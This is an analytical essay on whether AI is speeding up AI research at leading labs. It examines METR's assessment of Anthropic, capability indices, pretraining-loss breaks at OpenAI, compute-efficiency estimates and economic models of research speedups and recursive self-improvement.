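Brinsa gives an example of a public account differing from a private one. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public wording was consistent with that number but suggested a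 wider margin below 2.

METR also disclosed some weaknesses in the process. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its chips between safety and capabilities research. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future by criticizing redactions.

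### A single jump or a steeper slope

The acceleration might have been a one-time jump. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored far above the earlier trend. If one unusually good model raised the scores and growth then continued at the old rate, a line fitted through the recent models would overstate the current growth rate.

Suppose a company's models have been gaining 15 points a year. The table compares a single jump of 8 points with a doubling of that rate.

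| Months since the change | Gain with one jump and the old slope | Gain with no jump and twice the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.5 | 15 |
| 12 | 23 | 30 |
| 18 | 30.5 | 45 |

Nobody could tell the two apart after six months, but after a year they differ by 7 points, which is about half a year of progress at the old rate.

In April, Anthropic's situation matched the first row. Its system card for Mythos Preview gave a speedup of 1.9 if the new trend began with Opus 4.5 and 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6. The second figure depended almost entirely on Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, scored only 1 point above the old trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At the time, it was reasonable to interpret the results as a jump confined to one new family of models.

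Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argued that results from the public models alone were still consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in slope, but that results from the unreleased internal models were not. He reported that the internal models raised the estimated speedup from 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

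These additional models may not all be independent evidence of a new trend. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, an outside commenter, redrew METR's graph in several ways. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. The commenter took these two to be other versions of the public models.

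The redrawn graphs best support a combination of the two explanations, with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a steeper slope. The new slope was 1.63 times the old one, or 1.69 times when the commenter started it ten weeks later to give researchers time to make use of the new model. METR's ratio of 1.9 may therefore include part of a jump.

The recent slope was 34.8 points a year without the Mythos models, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos family. The two trends can't both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger Mythos models. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might be training the Opus models on output from Mythos, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. If so, a trend drawn through Opus alone would overstate the company's pace.

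Kaplan's newer scores exceed what the old trend plus a single jump would predict. At 15 points a year from 150 in October 2025, the old trend would have reached about 166 in November 2026, or 172 with the 5.8-point jump added. Fable 5.2 scored 179.4. Lifland also reports a score of 186.3 for an unreleased model, about 13 points above the equivalent prediction for early December. These differences are approximate because Anthropic may have recalculated the index since April. Still, explaining the scores by jumps would now require several within a year, which amounts to a steeper slope. A commenter on Lifland's post considered the unreleased model to be on trend with other recent releases, so its score is evidence that the faster pace has lasted, but not that progress is still accelerating.

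### OpenAI's earlier acceleration

A doubling also depends on the baseline. METR noted that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

Anthropic's earlier progress seems slow compared with OpenAI's. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's own index. OpenAI released these models in May 2024 and April 2025, so it gained 22 points in 11 months, or 24 a year. Anthropic gained about 15 points a year over much of the same period. Since October 2025, Anthropic has gained about 27 points a year, which is nearly double its earlier pace but only slightly faster than OpenAI's in 2024 and early 2025. This may also be why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes every developer.

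In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the simplest explanation for Anthropic's recent speedup is an advance in training that had reached OpenAI about a year earlier, rather than coding agents. The slope of OpenAI's trend on the public index roughly doubled in 2024, when the company began using large amounts of reinforcement learning to train reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's trend shows a similar doubling in late 2025. On this view, each company sped up once, and Anthropic now leads partly because it was already improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up.

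This is the most serious rival explanation, since it predicts a change of the size seen at Anthropic even if AI didn't help. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But reinforcement learning was already improving Anthropic's models before then. The company's October 2024 version of Sonnet scored 133, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 four months later with almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage lists both models among Kaplan's examples of gains that pretraining loss doesn't capture. Anthropic may still have expanded reinforcement learning later, but its first use of the method would have come too early to explain the change.

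METR also saw data on reinforcement learning and on how much compute Anthropic used for each kind of training, and it still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Anyone who doubts nostalgebraist's account on those grounds must rely on METR's interpretation of evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Future scores could help show whether a delayed advance in training or AI is responsible. A delayed advance in training should produce one change of slope and then a straight line. If AI is responsible and keeps getting more useful, the slope should keep rising unless some other constraint offsets it. One year of scores is not enough to detect such a curve. OpenAI also saw a change after its 2024 acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that its pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026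 as before.

### Hiring, chips and timing

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. New staff, more chips for experiments or lucky discoveries could still explain it instead of AI.

Hiring is a plausible part of the explanation. By the commenter dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. dprkay guessed that the number of capabilities researchers was growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 each year. Anthropic was also hiring during the baseline period, so hiring would raise the growth rate only to the extent that it had sped up or that the new people were unusually good. Another researcher preferred an explanation that readers can't assess, because Anthropic replaced it with "redacted non-AI factor".

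In explaining the jump at Mythos Preview in April, Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research done without significant help from the AI models of the time. It shared the details only with outside reviewers. If its account is right, the jump that first drew attention to the steeper trend is poor evidence of AI speeding up research, though better models since then could have sustained the new pace.

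The timing supports the same conclusion. Researchers need time to learn how to use a new model, and their resulting ideas need time to reach the next training run. dprkay guessed that this delay is three to six months for pretraining improvements, so Mythos Preview can't explain progress in late 2025. Only earlier models such as Opus 4.5, released that November, could have contributed then, and they had just begun to change how much code Anthropic's staff produced. The commenter hypothesized a speedup of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently.

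That is compatible with METR's two judgments, since METR credited AI mainly for the pace in October 2026. But it means the ratio of 1.9 averages months in which AI probably contributed little with months in which it may have contributed most of the gain, because one slope was fitted to the whole year. If the pace rose during the year, the average understates the current speedup and overstates the speedup in the first few months.

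### The benchmarks inside the index

All of these calculations have the same limits as the benchmarks they use. METR noted that Anthropic's tests were increasingly saturated, so the differences between its newest models depend more and more on a few hard tasks and on errors in those tasks. An index can give these tasks more weight, but it can't supply information missing from the test results.

Companies can replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, but this creates a different problem. As dprkay pointed out, benchmark designers respond to the latest models, and companies train their models with benchmarks in mind. Either could affect the trend. If Anthropic moved effort toward tasks that a program can grade, its index would rise faster even if the company's research as a whole had not sped up.

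Epoch AI found a sign of such unevenness in its April 2026 study of acceleration. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index. A single straight line best fit the fourth, which was based on a benchmark called WeirdML V2. Models taking that test get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggested that companies had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, but it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to detect a change.

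Making models better at benchmark tasks is a large part of the job of Anthropic's researchers, so a faster rise in an index of benchmark scores is more direct evidence of faster research than a count of code or hours. But it can't show that the models themselves have become correspondingly better at research, because the index contains the same kinds of tasks whose link to real research is in doubt. A model could gain 30 points by solving more problems with checkable answers and still be no better at deciding which experiment to run. Human reviewers would have to grade successive models on that kind of work for years before anyone could compare the rate of improvement with the AECI's.

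## Estimates of compute efficiency

A capability index rises when a company trains its models with more compute or when researchers find better ways to train them, while compute efficiency measures only the improvement in methods. Researchers call one such improvement a compute multiplier. For example, a better training dataset with a multiplier of 1.5 improves a model as much as 50% more training compute would.

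Compute efficiency is close to what AI researchers are paid to produce. Executives decide how many chips to buy, while researchers decide how to get the best model out of them. A jump in compute efficiency, if it can be measured, is therefore better evidence of faster research than a jump in an index.

### From training loss to a compute multiplier

Most estimates start with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to turn these probabilities into a score. Take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results:

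loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

This average is the model's loss, also known as cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25%, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.92 and 1.39, so the loss is 1.00 and the perplexity is 2.7. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

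To convert a drop in loss into a gain in compute efficiency, a company has to know how much extra compute would have lowered the loss with its old methods. Suppose it trains the same kind of model at several sizes and finds that each doubling of compute removes 10% of the remaining distance between the loss and a floor of 0.5. The floor exists because some of the text is unpredictable however good the model is.

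| Training compute, old method | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.900 |
| 2 units | 0.860 |
| 4 units | 0.824 |
| 8 units | 0.792 |

A new method that reaches 0.824 with one unit of compute matches the old method at four units, so its compute multiplier is 4. If the new model needed two units to get there, the multiplier is only 2. In general,

compute multiplier = (1/*g*) × [(*L*₀ − *E*) / (*L*₁ − *E*)]^(1/*α*),

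where *L*₀ and *L*₁ are the old and new losses, *E* is the floor, *g* is the factor by which training compute grew, and *α* describes how quickly loss falls with compute (0.152 in this example).

The estimate depends heavily on the floor. If the floor were 0.6 instead of 0.5, with the same *α*, the drop from 0.900 to 0.824 would correspond to nearly seven times the compute instead of four. Companies can estimate the floor from their own training runs, but they rarely publish the results.

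### Retraining old methods

Outsiders can avoid the problem by training models with old and new methods themselves. In an early example from 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, found that training an image classifier as good as the best of 2012 took 44 times less compute by 2019, so compute efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, did something similar for language models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The datasets began with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, and ended with much larger collections that used trained classifiers to pick out useful text. Patel and Han trained small models with different combinations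 of recipe and dataset. Models trained on different data have an advantage on different text, so they compared average results on ten fairly easy benchmarks instead of losses.

Better data improved compute efficiency by a factor of 12, and better recipes improved it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent. If they multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

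The largest of these training runs used 10^19 floating-point operations (individual additions and multiplications), and leading models use millions of times more. Patel and Han gave two reasons to expect a different split at that larger scale. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering helps it more than it would a large one. Many of the recipe changes were also meant to keep large runs from breaking down, so they benefit small runs little.

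### Fits across published models

Another approach is statistical. Researchers collect the results of many published models and fit an equation such as

performance = *a* + *b* log₁₀(compute) + *c* × (year of release).

If ten times the compute adds 10 points, and models released a year later score 5 points higher at the same compute, then a year of better methods is worth about a 3.2-fold increase in compute (the square root of ten). In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this method to more than 200 results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 5.3.

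Large models tend to be recent, so this kind of fit has trouble separating the effects of compute and time. It also requires knowing how much compute each developer used, which outsiders have had to guess for leading models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took less than 10^26 operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. If an analyst assumed five times the actual compute for one of those models, its estimated compute efficiency would be a fifth of the true value. Being wrong by the same factor for every model would not change the estimated growth rate, but nobody has reason to think that the guesses were equally wrong every year.

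### How far the gains depend on scale

The fit and the retraining experiment give different answers partly because a method's compute multiplier can depend on the size of the run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues started from an estimate that compute efficiency grew 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations of those years in small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain.

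Gundlach and colleagues explained much of the rest with larger experiments. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats the older LSTM design by a margin that grows with training compute. Counting that growing advantage, they could account for a gain of about 6,900-fold. The total therefore depends on model size, and small models have improved far more slowly than the headline figure suggests.

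If a method improves compute efficiency by a factor of 1.5 in a small test run, and that factor doubles with each hundredfold increase in compute, it would reach 12 in a run a million times larger. A researcher who relied on the test run would badly underrate this method, and could just as easily overrate one that helps only small models.

For this reason, a company's methods might also improve more slowly if its training runs stopped growing. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raised this possibility, since some methods may only prove useful at sizes nobody has tried yet. Like human researchers, AI agents can test ideas on small models with little compute, but a full-size test takes as much as it ever did.

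### The break in OpenAI's loss

The most direct evidence about leading models comes from the companies' own records. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss of 13 of the company's models, going back to GPT-3.5, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors can see from the data where OpenAI stands, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

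According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. The geometric mean probability the models gave to the next token thus rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

Most of the fall in loss is recent. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. For METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten, depending on the fitting method.

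A sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is not a sevenfold change in compute efficiency. On the invented curve above, starting from a loss of 0.90, a year of progress at the old rate is equivalent to using 1.5 times the compute, and a year at the new rate is equivalent to using about 26 times. Some of that 26-fold gain would come from larger training runs. If the company had also used ten times as much compute, its methods would have improved 2.6-fold. OpenAI did not publish each model's training compute or the curve needed for this conversion. Raschka wrote that he would love to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would answer much of the question.

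Part of the break may also come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Its models have used different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Suppose one model's tokenizer cuts a line of code into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and another's cuts it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The second model appears worse, but both predict the line equally well, with a total loss of 20. OpenAI adopted a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary for GPT-4o in 2024, and readers weren't sure whether the chart corrected for it. If it didn't, the chart hides some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the years before 2026 look flatter than they were. The switch came too early to cause the fall in 2026.

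The philosopher Toby Ord raised a different concern, that recent models have an advantage on a sample of code because they train more heavily on code. Ivanov looked into this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using 19 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models' losses on code, web pages and other text were strongly correlated, and the choice of text made little difference to his results. That makes Ord's explanation less likely for OpenAI too, although OpenAI's held-out sample is small and comes from a single company's code.

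### Two years of work arriving at once

Even a real break would not necessarily mean that research sped up in February 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026 it had a model, codenamed Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied what its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then trained larger models on chips it had accumulated but not used well. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would leave time for another large run, which outsiders usually expect to take three or four months.

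gw did not claim that this was certainly true, but regarded it as the explanation to beat and criticized METR for leaving it out. It does fit the timing better than a sudden gain from AI. Methods in a model that appeared in early 2026 mostly date from 2025, when coding agents were only beginning to change how much researchers produced. It also predicts that the loss will soon fall more slowly, once OpenAI has used up the backlog and the spare chips. If the fall continues at the same pace through 2027, gw's explanation will look much weaker.

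On December 4, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented Anthropic's loss curve, from its first Claude model to its latest internal ones. METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had been falling before then while OpenAI's was nearly flat. One would expect this difference if OpenAI was catching up on delayed work. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

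### Why the capability indices did not break

OpenAI's models' scores did not accelerate in early 2026 on either the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index. If the models had suddenly become much better at prediction, those scores would presumably have accelerated too.

On December 5, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures, which Techkoll described in a Swedish report, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they predict text and in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, for example by reasoning at length before they answer. Benchmarks usually let a model write as much as it needs, so its score can rise because it uses output better, even if its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's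 models may have improved mainly in their use of output before 2026 and mainly in prediction since.

This is a hypothesis from a METR note, and METR's notes get less review than its reports and don't necessarily represent the organization's view. The first half has good support, because benchmark scores jumped in 2024 with the first reasoning models, while OpenAI's loss was almost flat. The second half requires that progress in using output slowed just as prediction sped up. Suppose an index had been rising 14 points a year, 1 from better prediction and 13 from better use of output. If prediction then contributed seven times as much, the index would stay on its old line only if the contribution from output fell from 13 points to 7. Researchers could test this by giving old and new models the same benchmarks with a strict limit on how much they may write. If the hypothesis is right, the scores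 should show a break like the one in the loss.

### Anthropic's case against relying on loss

Pachocki wanted companies to agree on limits for loss, and to hold off from crossing each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argued that it was a poor basis for a limit. His best evidence combined OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Faisal gives the figures:

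| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

Most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning, and loss does not measure its effects. Measured by loss alone, the methods that produced o3 have a compute multiplier of about 1. A limit on loss set between 0.88 and 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Kaplan concluded that a model's loss gives only a rough lower bound on its capabilities.

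Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in loss by fitting the index scores of the 19 models in his sample, released between January 2025 and July 2026, to their loss and release date. At the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress would therefore remain if loss stopped improving. He was unsure whether this would hold for the leading companies, particularly if a limit on loss led them to put all their effort into other methods.

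A limit would also not stop research. Lorica reports Anthropic's point that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. Their compute efficiency would keep growing while their newest model's loss stayed the same, and outsiders would see the result only in the next large run. The same delay exists without a limit, because a company may test an improvement months before it trains a full-size model with it. Loss therefore lags behind research progress, though it is available earlier than tests of a finished product.

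Kaplan supported sharing loss data, but wanted it alongside a capability score measured once all training is finished, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposed placing outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures. This would help a great deal with estimating compute efficiency, because the most useful estimates are private, including those Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

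### Efficiency gains that AI found

In the best documented cases of AI making its own training more efficient, the gains are small. In May 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes many versions of a program, tests them and builds on the best. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in training Google's Gemini models, which made that operation 23% faster and cut total training time by 1%. The operation must therefore have taken up only about 5% of training time. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centers.

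These gains lower the cost of each calculation rather than the number of calculations, but the effect on a training budget is the same. A 1% cut in training time multiplies efficiency by about 1.01, so doubling efficiency would take around 70 improvements of that size. Google's training software was already highly optimized, so even 1% is a respectable result, and a company with thousands of agents might find many such improvements. But the published cases don't come close to explaining a doubling in the pace of progress.

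Much larger speedups are common on benchmarks, where the starting program is usually far from optimal. METR (2026) warned in July that agents may find good solutions to toy or textbook training problems without being able to improve the algorithms that leading companies use. Most of these benchmarks also lack a human baseline, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. This makes it hard to judge how impressive it is when an agent makes a training script ten times faster, because experts might do the same in an afternoon or manage only a factor of three in a month.

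The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, allows a fairer comparison. Participants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on eight identical graphics chips, so each new record is a measured gain in efficiency. Anyone can see the changes to the code and what inspired them. In *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (April 2026), METR classified 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026 by how deep the change was and where the idea came from. AI agents had begun to contribute. Each attempt starts from the best that people have managed so far, which makes the contest harder than most benchmarks. However, a gain in such a small model may disappear in a large one.

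AI may be particularly well suited to improving training data. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in datasets look like something automated researchers could find by filtering text in new ways, training a small model on each result, and checking whether it does better. If data has been the larger source of pretraining gains, automated researchers could speed up a large part of the work without deep ideas. They would still need chips for these trials, and filtering that helps a small model may not help a large one.

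### Separating AI from staff and chips

To find out how much of its compute efficiency came from AI, a company could keep a log like the record of the speedrun, listing the multiplier of each improvement and the source of the idea. Ten improvements of 1.1 each in a new model would together increase compute efficiency by a factor of 2.6. If agents had come up with three of them, the other seven would still give a factor of 1.9.

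But the log would not show AI's help with the other seven. A person may have had an idea in 2025 and tested it in 2026 only because an agent could write the code in an hour. Extra staff and extra chips also let a company test more ideas, and at the leading companies staff, chips and AI use have grown together. No one has published how much compute Codex's contributions to the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra saved. To estimate AI's contribution, outsiders have to assume how much a given amount of extra labor improves efficiency when the supply of chips is fixed.

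## How a speedup of researchers becomes a speedup of progress

Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra have each published an assumption of this kind. In April 2026, Greenblatt used his to convert a fourfold researcher speedup into a progress speedup of 1.75. In November, Cotra used hers to work backward from METR's measured doubling to a researcher speedup of about 10. The two calculations use nearly the same model.

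### From better methods to better models

A company's "effective compute" is its training compute multiplied by its compute efficiency, so it combines the two sources of better models. If a company uses four times the training compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 12-fold.

When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Let *f* be the share of past progress that came from better methods. If methods start to improve *m* times as fast, and training compute keeps growing as before, then

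progress speedup = *f* *m* + (1 − *f*).

Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research puts *f*, the share of progress that comes from better methods, at about two thirds. Methods must then improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because two thirds of 2.5 is 1.67 and training compute supplies the other 0.33. If methods account for only half of progress, they must improve three times as fast.

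Cotra also arrived at 2.5 to 3, then widened the range to 2 to 3 because METR's doubling is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of it. The low end follows from METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, which implies that progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. If the other causes also worked through better methods, those methods would be improving 1.3 times as fast as before without AI and 2.5 times as fast with it, so AI itself would be speeding up their improvement by a factor of about 1.9.

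### From faster researchers to better methods

Better methods take both researchers' labor and chips for experiments. Greenblatt and Cotra both combined the two in a Cobb-Douglas function:

*m* = *X*^*a* × *K*^(1 − *a*).

Here *X* is the researcher speedup, *K* is the ratio of experiment compute to what the company would otherwise have had, and *a* is the weight on labor. If researchers work twice as fast and have twice the chips, methods improve twice as fast. If the supply of chips is unaffected, *K* is 1 and *m* is *X*^*a*.

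Cotra gave labor and experiment compute equal weight, so *a* is one half and the researcher speedup is the square of *m*. For methods to improve two to three times as fast, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. Greenblatt set *a* at 0.55, so researchers who work four times as fast improve methods 4^0.55, or about 2.14, times as fast. Two thirds of 2.14 plus one third is 1.76, which he gave as 1.75.

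Greenblatt was unsure of the weight and also considered 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows how much the choice of weight matters when methods account for two thirds of progress.

| Weight on labor (*a*) | Progress speedup if researchers work 4 times as fast | Researcher speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 6.3 |
| 0.55 | 1.76 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.09 | 3.7 |

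The fourfold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported in March would already have doubled the pace of progress at a weight of 0.7, or raised it by a third at a weight of 0.3.

Other forecasters' figures imply weights within or near this range. Greenblatt understands the AI Futures Project's model to require a researcher speedup of about 8 for a doubling, or a weight of 0.44. Anthropic's statement in the spring implied a requirement of about 40, or a weight of 0.25. Greenblatt doubted the figure of 40 because in his formula a 40-fold speedup makes progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic hasn't published the model behind its estimate.

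Cotra and Greenblatt disagree less than their requirements of about 10 and 5.3 suggest. Changing the weight from 0.55 to 0.5 raises Greenblatt's figure to 6.3. Also lowering methods' share of progress from two thirds to one half raises it to 9. The rest of the gap comes from diminishing returns, which Greenblatt deliberately left out. Cotra thanked him for help with the modeling, so their similar results aren't independent confirmation.

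### Ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later gains take more work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), applies a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones to this problem. It measures the return to research by dividing the growth rate of compute efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which combines staff, experiments and AI labor. Published estimates suggest that compute efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. On these estimates, a laboratory has had to triple its effort every year to keep improving its methods at a steady pace.

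Suppose AI makes methods improve twice as fast. With equal weights and no additional chips, researchers must work 4 times as fast at the start. After six months, compute efficiency has tripled instead of growing by the usual factor of 1.73. It is then 1.73 times higher than it would have been, and with a return of 1, each further improvement takes 1.73 times as much effort. To keep methods improving twice as fast, research effort must be 2 × 1.73, or 3.46, times its usual level. Since only labor has sped up, researchers must now work 3.46², or 12, times as fast as usual.

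| Time at the doubled pace | Researcher speedup needed to keep it up |
|---|---|
| Start | 4 |
| 3 months | 6.9 |
| 6 months | 12 |
| 12 months | 36 |

On these assumptions, Cotra's figure of 10 corresponds to about five months of faster progress. If the return to research were 2, the requirement after six months would be 6.9 instead of 12. In either case, a researcher speedup that stopped growing would not sustain the new pace of progress for long.

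Better models could supply the growing speedup themselves, by speeding up the research that produces the next models. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this loop would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips. In Epoch AI's data, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If the return to research is 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15% for the loop to keep accelerating. By their estimate, each point since early 2025 has raised it by at most 9%. That figure spreads the fourfold speedup reported by staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. It is an upper bound because staff probably overstated the speedup and labor is only one part of research effort.

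Cunningham and colleagues therefore concluded that the acceleration was not yet self-sustaining, though they thought the loop was getting stronger. The staff's later informal reports don't clearly show it strengthening. The reported figure rose from 4 to 12 between March and October, while Anthropic's models gained perhaps 16 points on the company's own index, which works out to an increase of about 7% per point. But these reports are too imprecise to settle the question, and the September calculation came before METR's assessment. Cotra started from the opposite assumption, that more capable models would speed researchers up more and more, and noted that simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year.

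AI may also speed up progress only temporarily. If two parts of a training process each use half of the compute and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double, even if that part eventually needs no compute. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses chips at 50% of their theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expected AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, which makes such temporary speedups likely.

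In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden considered what would happen if AI did all the research. They estimated a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of recent progress into less than one, and about 20% that they would compress more than ten years.

### The dispute over chips for experiments

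A Cobb-Douglas function assumes that enough labor can make up for any shortage of chips, which many researchers doubt. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most of the AI researchers interviewed said the time experiments take to run was the main constraint on faster progress. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips, so a lot of extra thinking wouldn't help much.

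Economists express the disagreement through the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which Kwa used to describe how well code can replace other work. When *σ* is below 1, labor and chips are complements, and speeding up labor can only speed up progress to a limit. If labor and chips have equal weights and the supply of chips is fixed, methods can improve at most 2^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*)) times as fast. The table also shows the researcher speedup needed to double overall progress, again assuming that methods supply two thirds of progress and that there are no diminishing returns.

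| Elasticity (*σ*) | Highest possible speedup of methods | Researcher speedup needed to double progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | impossible |
| 0.7 | 5 | 11.6 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.7 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | no limit | 6.3 |
| 2.58 | no limit | 4.5 |

Epoch AI argued for a low ceiling on the speedup, citing an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) responds that such estimates transfer poorly to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise labor by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers but not of smarter ones, who might choose better experiments and stop bad ones early.

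Another objection in that note is that researchers need experiments rather than chips as such, and more efficient methods allow more experiments on the same chips. A skeptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and that better methods don't make those more numerous because the largest models grow too. Forethought replies that methods kept improving over the past decade even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply. This is a strong point against a hard limit, though a growing research workforce may have hidden some of the effect of having fewer experiments. Forethought gives more weight to the argument that some ways of improving AI, such as better scaffolding, may not depend on compute-heavy experiments, and that only one of them has to work. Its best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1, which would mean that chips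 constrain progress only after labor has grown enormously.

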